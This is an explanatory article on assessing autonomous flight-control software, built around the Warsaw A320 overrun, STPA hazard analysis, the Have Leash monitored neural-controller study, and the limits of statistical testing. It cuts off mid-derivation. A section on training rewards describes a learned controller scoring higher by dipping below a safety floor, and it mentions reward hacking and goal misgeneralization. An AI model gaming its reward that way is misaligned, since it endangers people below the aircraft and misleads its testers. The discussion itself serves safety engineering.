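# Testing autonomous flight-control software for reliability and safety

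## What reliability and safety mean for flight software

Flight-control software reads an aircraft's sensors and operates its control surfaces, engines and brakes. On an airliner, the pilots control the aircraft through this software, while on an uncrewed aircraft the software may do all of the flying. Programmers wrote the rules in most such software by hand, but a newer kind is trained on data or in simulation, and some software keeps adjusting itself during the flight. Testers need to find out whether any of this software does what its designers want and whether it might do harm that they never intended.

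Reliability is the probability that the software does what its designers want, for a stated time under stated conditions. Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm, whether or not the software is doing its assigned task.

Code does not wear out, so the probability that software fails depends on the conditions it encounters. The software-safety researcher Tim Kelly writes in *Fundamental Principles of Software Safety Assurance* that software "will never fail randomly"; it does the wrong thing only if its design makes it do so. If a flaw shows only when an aircraft lands on a flooded runway with a tailwind, the software fails about as often as aircraft land in those conditions.

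Designers' wishes are hard to test against because they are partly unwritten. Testers instead compare the software with its intended behaviour, meaning the behaviour specified in the written requirements. Software can meet those requirements on every flight and still do something nobody wanted.

### The overrun at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 with 70 people aboard ran off the end of a 2,800 m runway at Warsaw, struck an embankment and burned. One pilot and one passenger died. *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) describes the landing second by second.

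Other crews had reported windshear, a sudden change in the wind along the flight path, so the pilots added about 20 knots to their approach speed, as Lufthansa's manual allowed. They were flying even faster when they crossed the 50 ft point, at 159 knots compared with a reference speed of 130. The wind had also shifted behind them, and the tailwind at touchdown was 18 knots, above the limit of 10. They banked the aircraft slightly to counter the crosswind, and it touched down on its right wheels.

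The A320's software keeps the braking devices locked until the aircraft is on the ground, for a good reason. Two years earlier a thrust reverser had deployed on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 during its climb, and all 223 people aboard died. But no sensor reports "on the ground" as such, and Airbus's engineers had to pick measurements to stand in for it:

- The ground spoilers, panels on the wing that destroy its lift, would rise if the shock absorbers on both main landing gears were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg on each, or if the wheels on both gears were turning faster than 72 knots.
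- The thrust reversers would deploy only if both shock absorbers were compressed.
- The wheel brakes would work once the wheels on both gears were turning at more than 80% of a speed that the brake computer calculated. (Elsewhere in the same document the investigators give 72 knots for the brakes as well.)

At Warsaw none of these conditions held for the first nine seconds.

| Time (UTC) | Distance past runway threshold | Ground speed | Event |
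|---|---|---|---|
| 15:33:48 | 770 m | 170 kt | Right main gear touches |
| 15:33:51 | 1,028 m | 164 kt | Nose gear touches |
| 15:33:52 | 1,113 m | 164 kt | Pilots select full reverse thrust |
| 15:33:57 | 1,525 m | 154 kt | Left main gear touches; spoilers and reversers unlock |
| 15:33:59 | 1,680 m | 148 kt | Spoilers fully raised |
| 15:34:02 | 1,900 m | 132 kt | Reversers at full available power |
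| 15:34:19 | 2,800 m | 72 kt | End of runway |

The pilot flying pressed the brakes right after the aircraft first touched the runway, and when nothing happened he asked his colleague to help. The wheel brakes began to work about four seconds after the left gear touched down. The crew could not override the lock on the spoilers and reversers.

In *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, the aeronautical engineer Leyman (1996) worked out why the conditions failed together. At 149 knots the wing was still carrying an estimated 49.5 tonnes of an aircraft that weighed about 59. That left 9.3 tonnes on the wheels, and compressing both shock absorbers took 12.6 tonnes. Even with the wings level, he reckoned, braking would have started about four seconds late. The wheel-speed condition was not met either, because the tyres, three of the four well worn, skated on standing water and did not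 spin up. The spoilers would have put more weight on the wheels, but they could not rise until enough weight was already there, and it built up only slowly while they stayed down.

Nothing in this chain malfunctioned. On a slide headed "Correctness != Safety", Kelly reviews the computers involved and concludes that all of them worked to specification. A tester who checked the braking logic against its written requirements would have called it reliable.

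In Leyman's model, removing only the delay caused by the logic stops the aircraft in 2,745 m, which is 85 m less than the 2,830 m he counts as available. That margin is thin, because the model rests partly on parameters he estimated from experience. Removing the skating as well shortens the distance to 2,510 m. But keeping the approach to 20 knots above the reference speed, and changing nothing else, gives 2,700 m, so a slower approach would also have saved the aircraft. Leyman thought it unhelpful to single out one cause. The Main Commission put the crew's decisions first and treated the braking design as a limit on the crew's ability to correct them. It asked Airbus to study an emergency override.

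### When doing nothing is harmful

Software can also be shown to be safe without being shown to be reliable. *From Skepticism to Understanding*, by Daw and Holloway, describes a neural network (a program whose behaviour comes from numerical weights set by training) that estimates the health of a battery in a flight recorder's backup power supply. Its assessors showed that it would do no harm; a wrong estimate does not move any control surface. They could not fully show that it did its job, because they could not establish that its data were representative of service. This leaves its reliability unproven but does not show that it is unreliable.

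Flight-control software can seldom make an aircraft safe by shutting down. A car whose software loses its sensors can usually brake to a halt, but an aircraft has to keep producing lift and stay under control until it is on the ground. If the software stops sending commands on final approach, the aircraft carries on wherever it was heading. Hazard analysis, the process of listing possible dangers, should therefore cover functions that go missing as well as functions that act wrongly.

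The Lauda Air and Warsaw accidents show that reverse thrust can be fatal if it deploys in flight or is unavailable on a short wet runway. If engineers make the interlock require more proof that the aircraft has landed, the reversers deploy less often in flight but more often too late. Airbus relaxed this condition on the later A330 and A340, where by Leyman's account one main gear and the nose gear are enough. That would have started the braking much earlier at Warsaw, but with less proof that the aircraft was on the ground. Changing the threshold cannot make both errors rarer, so reducing both requires a better way of sensing the ground.

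In flight software, reliability and safety overlap when losing a function can hurt someone, because the function's reliability is then part of the aircraft's safety. If the loss would only spoil the mission, reliability and safety are distinct, and a tester needs separate evidence for each.

### The distinction in airworthiness law

American law has made the same distinction for decades. The rule for transport aeroplanes is section 25.1309 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes and enforces. An early version, preserved in the FAA's *Equipment systems and installations* (2022), sets out two duties. Required equipment must perform its intended functions under any foreseeable operating condition, and its designers must prevent hazards to the aeroplane if it malfunctions or fails.

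The older European counterpart, *JAR 25.1309* (2022), shows that a system can be required to be safe without being required to be reliable. Systems for non-essential services did not have to work under all foreseeable conditions, but they could not be a source of danger themselves or interfere with essential services. Similarly, the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the rule that last overhauled section 25.1309, drops an old demand that installed equipment "function properly" where safe operation does not depend on that function. A coffee maker, for example, may be unreliable as long as it does not start a fire.

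Since 1970 the rule has also required failures with worse effects to be rarer. The rule for small aeroplanes, *Equipment, systems, and installations* in the Code of Federal Regulations, states this principle most plainly. It requires a "logical and acceptable inverse relationship" between the probability of a failure and the severity of its effects. Regulators sort the effects into five classes.

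| Severity class | Roughly what it means | Word in the small-aeroplane rule | Usual ceiling per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious injury or death for a few | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ |
| Major | Significant loss of margin; much more work for the crew | Remote | 10⁻⁵ |
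| Minor | Slight loss of margin or extra work | None | 10⁻³ |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | None | None |

The numbers are the orders of magnitude that certification engineers customarily attach to the rule's words for large aeroplanes. The rule itself doesn't contain them. A rate of 10⁻⁹ is one event in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying.

Such rates suit parts that break better than they suit software, and the FAA's definitions, as printed in the Federal Register, help explain why. A "failure" is an occurrence after which a component no longer functions as intended. An error, such as a mistake in a requirement, does not count as a failure, though it may lead to a "failure condition", the dangerous state of the aircraft that the severity classes grade. Nothing at Warsaw stopped functioning as its engineers had specified, so adding up the failure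 rates of the parts would have produced a good figure without revealing the problem.

For software, regulators therefore assign each function a design assurance level instead, from A for the most critical down to E, which determines how rigorous development must be under the industry's software standards. The levels correspond to the five severity classes, and severity depends on the type of aircraft and where it flies. According to the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, level D may be enough on a small uncrewed aircraft even for a system whose failure could lead to loss of control.

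### Intent, correctness and innocuity

In December 2015, the FAA brought together engineers from industry and government to reduce the many detailed objectives in its standards to a few. The result was three Overarching Properties. *Understanding the Overarching Properties* (Holloway, 2019), written for NASA, sets them out. The idea is that a product with all three deserves approval, however its makers built it.

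Intent means that the written record correctly and completely captures what all stakeholders want from the product, including the constraints set by the safety assessment and the regulations. Correctness means that the product does what the record specifies in all foreseeable conditions of use, including abnormal ones. Innocuity means that any part of the product the record does not require has no unacceptable impact. One reason for this third property is that reused components often include functions the new aircraft does not need.

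Holloway acknowledges that nobody has yet conclusively shown the three properties to be sufficient, and the document is not official guidance. Having one property also doesn't imply having another. For example, a product with a faulty specification can have Correctness but lack Intent.

Reliability requires Intent and Correctness, because to do what people want, software needs a sound record of what they want and has to follow it. Safety requires both of these as well as Innocuity, which covers only what the other two leave out. A constraint such as "do not reverse thrust in flight" is part of what people want from the product, so writing it down properly is a matter of Intent and obeying it is a matter of Correctness.

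Warsaw is a good test of the mapping. The requirements called for the lock on the spoilers and reversers, so by the letter of the definitions the braking logic had Correctness and did not violate Innocuity. It lacked Intent because the recorded requirement was "both shock absorbers compressed" where people wanted "on the ground". Kelly, who works with a different set of principles, treats the accident both as a good requirement that lost its meaning when engineers broke it down into sensor readings and as a hazardous side effect of a design decision. The two schemes differ mostly in how they classify the flaw. Under either one, the software would have passed every test against its requirements. To find the flaw, somebody had to question the requirements themselves and ask what would happen in a fast, wet landing on one wheel. The automatic nose-down trim behind the Boeing 737 MAX crashes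 of 2018 and 2019 raised a similar question about what engineers had specified.

### Learned software, adaptive software and the loop

The FAA separates two kinds of artificial intelligence by whether they change after release. Its term "learned" AI refers to learned software, which developers train on data or in simulation and freeze before flight. "Learning" AI is a form of adaptive software, which changes its own parameters during flight.

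The version of learned software that passes its tests on the ground is the version that flies, so the test results apply to it. Developers may collect data in service and train an improved version, but each new version needs its own assurance. Adaptive software keeps learning in operation, so there is no fixed version to assess. The FAA concludes that either the evidence has to address the learning process itself or the safeguards have to work during operation. It regards such systems as a research topic and thinks they may need new regulations.

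A trained neural network is hard to assess even when it is frozen. In conventional development, engineers derive detailed requirements from general ones and trace each piece of code back to a requirement. The FAA accepts that this tracing fails for a trained network, because its thousands of weights, each used in simple arithmetic, don't correspond to any written requirement. This weakens the usual case for Correctness, and arguably weakens the case for Innocuity more. Engineers can often find the unwanted function in a hand-written program, but in a neural network the same weights produce both wanted and unwanted behaviour.

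Without a chain of reasons from requirement to code, a lot depends on the operating domain, the stated range of conditions in which the software is meant to work. The Warsaw accident shows how small the margin at the edge of that domain can be, even for conventional logic. Leyman calculated that the A320's braking conditions would work at up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed. Airbus's manual allowed pilots to add 15 knots and Lufthansa's allowed 20, so Lufthansa crews had a margin of 3 knots, in weather that might bring 30-knot winds. Holloway warns against setting the domain's limits by dismissing whatever seems very unlikely or by demanding cover for everything imaginable. In his reading of history, underestimating the range has been the greater danger.

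The remaining idea is the closed loop, in which the controller and the aircraft respond to each other over time. The controller moves an elevator, the aircraft pitches, the sensors register the new attitude, and that reading shapes the next command. Feeding recorded sensor data to a controller and checking its outputs is informative, but a bad output in that test doesn't affect the next input, as it would in flight. In flight, a small error may die away, or it may carry the aircraft into a state that was absent from the training data, where the next error is larger. The A320's spoilers were stuck in this kind of loop because they needed a load to deploy, and only deploying them could supply that load quickly. Examining the spoiler logic apart from the wing would not have revealed the problem.

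### An invented case: following a target

Suppose a company trains a controller in simulation, freezes it and installs it in a small uncrewed aircraft that has to follow a vehicle on the ground. The customer wants the aircraft to stay within 500 m of the vehicle for 95% of a sortie. The aircraft must never fly below 1,000 ft, because there are people and masts underneath.

In a one-hour sortie, the aircraft is allowed to be out of range for up to three minutes in total. Suppose that on Monday it stays in range for 58 minutes but dips to 900 ft for ten seconds over a village. The controller has met its tracking requirement but broken its safety limit, even though nobody was hurt. On Tuesday the aircraft loses the vehicle behind a ridge after 20 minutes, circles at 2,000 ft until fuel runs low, then flies home. The controller has failed its tracking requirement and the customer got nothing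 for the money, but nobody was in danger.

However, Tuesday's flight was safe only because the controller kept flying the aircraft. If it had lost the vehicle and stopped sending commands, the aircraft could have sunk below 1,000 ft. Staying in the air is therefore a matter of both reliability and safety, while following the vehicle is a matter of reliability only.

The two requirements also pull against each other, if the 500 m is a straight line from aircraft to vehicle. At 1,000 ft, which is 305 m, the aircraft can be up to 396 m away along the ground and still be in range:

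√(500² − 305²) ≈ 396 m

At 500 ft the same calculation gives 476 m, and the area in which the aircraft counts as in range is 44% larger. A controller scored in training only on staying close therefore scores higher by flying low. The company could subtract points for low flight, but this would not guarantee that the aircraft never flies low, because better tracking could earn more points than the penalty removes.

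The two requirements are also different kinds of claim. The 95% is a proportion that the company can estimate from the sorties it has flown, while "never" covers every sortie the aircraft will ever fly.

Engineers also need to specify what the 1,000 ft is measured from. If the customer means height above the ground but the engineers record height above sea level, because that is what the altimeter gives them, the controller can meet the recorded requirement and still cross a 700 ft hill with 300 ft to spare.

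## Listing the harmful actions to test for

A tester who works only from the company's written requirements would pass the flight over the 700 ft hill, because the aircraft never went below 1,000 ft above sea level. To fail the flight, the tester also needs a list of harms, drawn up by asking what could go wrong. Aviation engineers have an established method for starting such a list, and a newer one that examines more closely what the software might do.

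### Functional hazard assessment

The established method is functional hazard assessment. *What is Functional Hazard Assessment and How to Perform it* (Vilaginés, 2023) describes it as a systematic, top-down examination of functions. Engineers list each thing the aircraft has to do, such as slowing down on the runway. They then record what would happen if the aircraft failed to do it or did it wrongly, and assign each entry a severity class. The FAA's current guidance on the rule for transport aeroplanes, *AC 25.1309 1B*, lists three levels at which to look for these hazards: the whole aeroplane, its systems and its individual pieces of equipment.

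For the target-following aircraft, the company might name two functions: holding height and following the vehicle. It would obviously list the loss of either function, but it could more easily overlook errors in following. For example, the controller might lock on to a different vehicle and follow it out of the area where the aircraft has permission to fly.

This gives the company a first list of harms, but not the commands that would cause them. The method also starts from the engineers' definitions of the functions. At Warsaw, "reversers unavailable on the runway" would have been a natural entry, but no broken part caused it.

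### STPA, from losses to causes

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is based on the idea that accidents come from inadequate control, so a harmful command matters whether or not anything has broken. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the method into four steps.

**Losses and hazards.** The analysts first agree on the losses, which are outcomes that people with a stake in the aircraft refuse to accept and can include a failed mission. Then they list the hazards, the states of the aircraft that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions. Leveson and Thomas give practical rules for this list. "Altimeter failure" is a cause, not a hazard, because a hazard is a state of the whole system. "In flight" is not a hazard either, because an aircraft has to fly. The word "unsafe" should not appear, since it doesn't specify what to look for, and a list of more than about ten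 hazards is usually too detailed.

The target-following aircraft might have three hazards:

- The aircraft is less than 1,000 ft above the ground.
- The aircraft is out of control.
- The aircraft spends more than 5% of the sortie over 500 m from the vehicle.

The analysts label each hazard with the losses it can cause, which separates safety hazards from reliability hazards in the same list. The third hazard, for example, leads only to a failed mission, so it affects reliability but not safety.

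**Control structure.** Next the analysts draw a diagram of who commands what and what information comes back. Here an operator on the ground instructs the controller, the controller moves the control surfaces and sets the engine, and the altimeter, satellite receiver and camera send back data. The diagram can reveal a flaw before anyone runs a test. The floor is a height above the ground, but nothing in this diagram provides the controller with the ground's elevation. The company would have to add a terrain map or a downward-pointing radar.

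The analysts then identify **unsafe control actions** by checking each command in the diagram for the four ways it could lead to a hazard.

| Kind of unsafe action | Example in the target-following aircraft |
|---|---|
| Not giving a command that the aircraft needs | The controller commands no climb while the ground ahead is rising |
| Giving a command that is harmful in the situation | The controller commands a descent towards the vehicle at 1,000 ft |
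| Giving a command too early, too late or out of order | The controller commands a climb when the ridge is already too close to clear by 1,000 ft |
| Stopping a command too soon or continuing it too long | The controller starts a descent at 2,000 ft and continues it past 1,000 ft |

Each entry has to state the situation in which the action is harmful, because a descent that is harmful at 1,000 ft may be fine at 3,000 ft. This must be the actual situation, not the one the instruments indicate, because wrong readings are considered in the next step, as causes. Analysts must keep an entry even if there is a safeguard, such as an operator who could take over, since the safeguard might also fail. Reversing an entry gives a rule that a tester can try to break, such as "the controller must not command a descent at or below 1,000 ft".

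**Causal scenarios.** Finally, the analysts ask why the controller might give the harmful command and why a good command might not work. In the late climb example, the terrain map may be out of date, or the map may be right but the network was never trained on steep ridges. Or the controller may command the climb in time, but a heavy aircraft on a hot day climbs too slowly. Each of these causes needs a different test. Abdulkhaleq's doctoral dissertation develops algorithms for generating such test cases from STPA results.

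Leveson and Thomas apply STPA to an automatic wheel brake. In one of their scenarios, the aircraft lands but the brake controller gets no signal that it has touched down. The possible causes they list include wheels hydroplaning on a wet runway and conflicting signals in a crosswind landing, which is very close to what happened at Warsaw. This is weak evidence that STPA would have caught the flaw in advance, because they were writing 25 years after Warsaw and their opening chapter describes an accident of this kind.

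### The Have Leash study

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) applies STPA to a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash. A neural network would fly a wingman aircraft into formation with a lead aircraft flown by a human. The wingman would be either a Learjet or the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. A run-time monitor would correct any command that threatened a collision or took the wingman out of the test range. As backups to the monitor, safety trips would hand the aircraft back to the pilot at preset limits, and a safety pilot could take over at any time.

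The analysis has five losses and six hazards. Four hazards are physical: flying too close to something, losing control, leaving the permitted airspace, and manoeuvring violently enough to harm the pilot or the airframe. The other two are failing to save the test data and failing to carry out the planned operations. Hobbs and colleagues point out that these two affect safety as well as reliability, because a wasted test means another flight, which puts the pilots at risk again.

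The team drew 17 kinds of signal inside the wingman, and more between the aircraft and the ground. Some of what they found:

| Unsafe action | Possible cause | Resulting requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The network commands a manoeuvre that brings the aircraft too close together | Its training took no account of safety limits | Penalise violations during training, or train with a monitor in place |
| The network sends a command too late | It has fallen out of step with the monitor | Run both from the same clock |
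| The monitor sends a harmful speed command | It uses feet per second where the next component expects knots | Make units and formats match |
| The monitor provides no safe command | Someone switched it off, then on again when the aircraft were already too close | Warn the crew before they switch it back on |
| A safety trip ends a test needlessly | Sensor noise near a limit | Train the network to stay within limits despite noise |
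| The safety pilot takes over too early | The pilot does not know the limits well | Brief the pilot on the limits before every test |

Only the harms in the first two rows start with the network, so testing the network alone would miss much of this list. For example, the monitor could steer the wingman into jet wash, the turbulent air behind the lead aircraft, while avoiding a collision, because it has no information about jet wash. The team made the safety pilot, rather than the monitor, responsible for watching for it.

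The exercise also showed that the design needed six more signals, and the team decided that the interface should check any new range boundary before the monitor receives it. Otherwise the crew could enter a boundary that the aircraft was already too close to avoid crossing.

However, the study was done on paper, without a flight, so it cannot show whether any of these protections works, how often the network would give a harmful command, or whether the pilot would react in time. Hobbs and colleagues leave the acceptable rates of missed and needless interventions for the design stage. Many of their requirements call for someone to follow a "contingency plan", and they admit that writing those plans is a substantial task. The published tables cover only eight of the 17 internal signals, one of them in a single line.

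The analysis also assumes favorable conditions, with daylight, good visibility, no nearby traffic apart from a camera aircraft, and no adversary. The team assumes that somebody will notice if conditions go beyond what it foresaw, and the pilots are then supposed to take over and end the test. That assumption seems to me the weakest part of the study for anyone applying it to an aircraft with nobody on board.

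### Turning the requirements into measurements

A list of harms becomes useful for testing once a computer can check a flight log against it. Let d(t) be the distance to the vehicle at time t, and h(t) the height above the ground. The two requirements for the target-following aircraft are then:

(time with d(t) ≤ 500 m) ÷ (length of sortie) ≥ 0.95

h(t) ≥ 1,000 ft at every time t

A computer can answer yes or no to both, but a tester also wants to know how close the aircraft came to breaking the floor. The robustness value gives this as a single number, the minimum over the flight of the height minus 1,000 ft:

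robustness = minimum of [h(t) − 1,000 ft]

A flight whose lowest point is 1,040 ft scores +40, one that sinks to 960 ft scores −40, and Monday's dip to 900 ft scores −100. Testers can use these scores to rank thousands of simulated flights, and a search program can use them to look for worse ones.

The formula needs details that "never below 1,000 ft" does not specify. If "the flight" includes take-off and landing, the score is never better than −1,000, because the aircraft starts and ends on the ground. The company therefore has to define when the measurement starts and stops. The controller should not determine when the landing has begun, because it could then end the measurement just before a violation. The log also needs frequent readings, since one reading a minute has only a one-in-six chance of catching Monday's ten-second dip. If the height measurement can be wrong by 50 ft, a score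 of +40 does not show that the aircraft stayed above the floor.

The score also omits duration, so ten seconds and ten minutes at 900 ft both give −100, although ten minutes endangers people for much longer.

Hobbs and colleagues write their collision limit in the same form, as the distance between the aircraft minus the minimum safe distance. Some of their other formulas show how easily a requirement changes when it is written as a formula. One requirement says the wingman should close in at less than 10 ft per second when it is between 100 and 300 ft from the lead. The printed formula gives the closing speed but no limit, so a computer could not use it to check whether a flight had passed. Another rule, as worded, lets the wingman fly level with the lead, but its formula does not. Someone who knows the purpose of each requirement therefore still has to check the formula.

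### Why a training reward is not a requirement

Developers often train a controller by reinforcement learning, in which the software tries out actions in simulation and adjusts itself to increase a score called the reward. A high reward does not show that the controller meets its requirements, even if they are included in the reward. The reward is usually a weighted sum, so better tracking can outweigh the penalty for flying low.

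Suppose the target-following controller earns one point for each second in range and loses ten for each second below the floor. During a one-hour sortie, the vehicle drives behind a ridge. If the aircraft stays high, it loses the vehicle for the permitted three minutes, meets both requirements and scores 3,420. If it dips below the 1,000 ft floor for ten seconds, it stays in range for the whole hour and scores 3,600 − 100 = 3,500. The training therefore favours the flight that broke the safety limit.

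With a penalty of 20 points per second, the ten-second dip scores 3,400, which is less than the score for staying within the limit. But if a five-second dip is enough to keep the vehicle in range, it scores 3,500, and breaking the limit is again the higher-scoring choice. Developers can also end the training run as soon as the aircraft breaks a limit, which is how Hobbs and colleagues propose to treat the safety trips. The controller then loses only the points it would have earned afterwards, and there are few of those left near the end of a sortie.

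The training maximizes expected reward, so it discourages rare violations even less. A violation that happens on one flight in 10,000 lowers the expected reward per flight by a ten-thousandth of the penalty.

The reward may also fail to describe what its designer wanted. Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023), in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, discuss reward hacking, in which the software finds a way to score highly that its designer did not intend. They also give an example in which the score is right but the software learns the wrong goal. A programmer thinks the software has learned to reach a goal square on a grid, but it has only learned to move to a green square, and the two behaviours look identical until somebody changes the colour.

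Penalties are still useful because a controller that seldom approaches a limit leaves the monitor and the pilot less to do. Hobbs and colleagues use them for what they call soft safety constraints, such as staying at least 50 ft behind the lead aircraft's tail at close range. The monitor does not enforce these constraints, and the safety pilot is required to know this. Testers should likewise treat the penalty as part of the training method. They must fly the frozen version and measure its height to find out whether the controller stays above the floor.

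### Can the list be complete?

People can only list the harms they think of, so their lists may be incomplete. An appendix to the FAA's *AC 23 1309 1E*, which gives guidance for small aeroplanes, calls its example functional hazard assessment a "partial list". Leveson and Thomas likewise put "Etc." at the end of their list of reasons why a brake controller might miss a touchdown.

They do call one part of the method, the four kinds of unsafe control action, "provably complete". This is plausible, but it doesn't extend to the situations that make an action unsafe. Every harmful descent command fits somewhere in the table above, but an analyst using the table could still fail to consider a ridge, an old map or a hot day.

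Leveson and Thomas also reply that in every evaluation they know of, STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more. They add that in some cases the analysts did not know the system had already had an accident, and only STPA found its cause. These results would be impressive, but Leveson and Thomas advocate the method, and their handbook refers readers to workshop presentations for evidence. Finding more causes than another method also doesn't show how many remain. The scenario step, where most of the open-ended thinking happens, is still changing. *STPA Scenarios New Approach* (Thomas, 2024) presents a different way of doing it.

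A third reply, which I find more convincing, is that testers can check for a hazard without knowing its cause. The robustness value for the floor turns negative whenever the aircraft flies too low, whether the reason is an old map or something no analyst imagined. The company therefore needs a complete list of the hazards, which are few, more than a complete list of their endless possible causes. The causes still matter for choosing test conditions, because a floor violation that happens only near steep ridges will not show up in flights over a plain.

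This doesn't help with a hazard that is missing from the list. Analysts using STPA may notice a missing hazard when they find an unsafe action that matches none of the listed ones, but somebody has to think of the action first. If nobody at the company considers that a driver might look up at the aircraft and swerve, nobody will check the flights for it.

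## What failure-free flying hours can and cannot show

Flying for a long time without an accident is evidence about every hazard, including those the analysts missed, because an unlisted hazard can still cause an accident in flight. A test programme can collect enough of this evidence about ordinary failures, but not nearly enough about the rarest ones.

### How many hours a claim takes

Suppose the software fails at a constant rate of λ per flight hour, and a failure in one hour makes a failure in the next neither more nor less likely. The probability of a clean record over n hours is then

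P(no failures in n hours) = e^(−λn)

The higher the rate, the less likely a clean record becomes. Testers find the highest rate that still fits the record by setting this probability to 5%:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20) ÷ n ≈ 3/n

This is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, fewer than 5% of such tests would finish without a failure. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below the limit, because that probability would also depend on what people knew about the software before the test.

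Applied to the usual ceilings for each severity class, the formula gives these test times:

| Ceiling per flight hour | Clean hours needed | One aircraft flying continuously | A thousand aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ (minor) | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 10⁻⁵ (major) | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| 10⁻⁷ (hazardous) | 30 million | 3,420 years | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁹ (catastrophic) | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

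A single failure during the test raises the last figure from 3 billion hours to about 4.7 billion.

The target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour is not excessive. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. Each aircraft also carries many critical systems.

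### What 100 clean sorties show

If the target-following aircraft flies 100 one-hour sorties and meets both its requirements on every one, the upper limit on its probability of failure is about 3% per sortie (3/100).

That result is useful for vehicle tracking because the customer can decide whether losing the vehicle on up to 3% of sorties is acceptable. Another 200 clean sorties would lower the limit to 1%. The measurement is still useful if there are a few failures. If the aircraft loses the vehicle on four sorties out of 100, the best estimate of the failure rate is 4% and the upper limit is about 9%.

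The same 3% is much less reassuring for the 1,000 ft floor. If a customer flies 1,000 sorties a year, the test record does not rule out 30 dips below the floor each year. Showing that crashes happen less than once in 100,000 hours would take 3,000 times as much flying as the company has done.

The company has a robustness value for each sortie, so it knows more than the count of 100 passes. A fleet that never sank below 1,500 ft looks safer than one that often sank to 1,010 ft. But using ordinary heights to predict a rare dip assumes that the controller's behaviour changes smoothly as conditions get worse. Littlewood and Strigini warn against assuming this of software, which can work well until a particular combination of inputs makes it fail completely.

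Testing can therefore measure reliability for only some claims. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), Ashmore, of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case but probably not in all.

### Attempts to shorten the test

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli examined the ways to avoid these test times and rejected all of them. If software failed at their target rate of once in a billion ten-hour missions, testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait 114 years on average for the first failure.

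Testing faster than real time helps only if the software runs rarely. Software that takes one input a month and processes it in a tenth of a second could go through the necessary inputs in 16 days. Flight-control software takes ten or more inputs a second, so there is no idle time to skip. Parallel computing has weakened this objection since 1993. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reports that the car company Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles by 2020, against 20 million driven. However, simulated hours count only as far as the simulator reproduces what goes wrong in the air, and that is hardest to check for the rarest events.

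Testers could instead fix each bug they find and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which a program's probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as its programmers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 bugs were removed, but the 23rd would take about 340,000 years to appear. Bugs that cause frequent failures show up first, so each later bug takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the software less. In a command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, nearly 12 times as much testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold.

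The third idea is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the majority decide. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But when the researchers Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would allow, because some inputs are hard for everybody. A feasible test might also miss these joint failures. If two versions fail together once in ten million hours, 100 years of testing would probably show no joint failure. There is little reason to expect learned software to do better, since networks trained in the same simulator are all trained on its errors.

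Butler and Finelli conclude that engineers must either require less reliability from the software or give up on measuring it. British guidance for nuclear power stations took the first approach. According to Littlewood and Strigini, assessors could never assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion when the software has to act. Showing that failure rate takes about 30,000 demands without a failure, and separate safety mechanisms have to provide the rest of the protection.

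### How far ahead a clean record reaches

Littlewood and Strigini ask what a clean record says about the future. For an observer who starts with no knowledge of the software and has seen t₀ clean hours, the probability of another t clean hours is

P(next t hours clean) = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the chance of no failure is one half, so after 1,000 clean hours the odds are even that the next 1,000 will also be clean. The chance of 10,000 more clean hours is 9%, and the chance of a million more is 0.1%. For the target-following aircraft, 100 clean hours give even odds that the next 100 will be clean.

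The formula depends on how one represents "no knowledge", and other choices change the numbers somewhat. Littlewood and Strigini argue that no such choice closes a gap of several orders of magnitude between the hours tested and the hours claimed. An observer who wants even odds of a million failure-free hours after testing for only a thousand must be almost that confident before testing starts.

### Adding what people knew before the test

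Before testing, engineers usually know how they built and checked the software and how similar software has behaved. Bayesian inference combines this knowledge with the test results. The assessor first assigns a probability to each possible failure rate. Together these probabilities are called the prior, and the assessor updates them with the results.

Nobody can honestly give a probability for every possible failure rate. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a belief that the evidence supports, such as "90% confident that the rate is below this goal". The method then uses the prior that gives the most pessimistic answer among all those consistent with that belief. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes an early version.

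Zhao and colleagues apply it to self-driving cars. American drivers have about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. In their example, a company aims to build a car 100 times safer than this and is 90% confident, before any road test, that it has succeeded. The company wants to be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as a human driver.

The most pessimistic prior puts the 90% exactly at the company's goal, ε = 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per mile. It puts the other 10% just above the human rate, p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, because a car only slightly too dangerous is the hardest to expose. The odds in the car's favour are therefore 9 to 1, and 95% confidence needs 19 to 1. Driving n clean miles multiplies the odds by e^((p − ε)n), so

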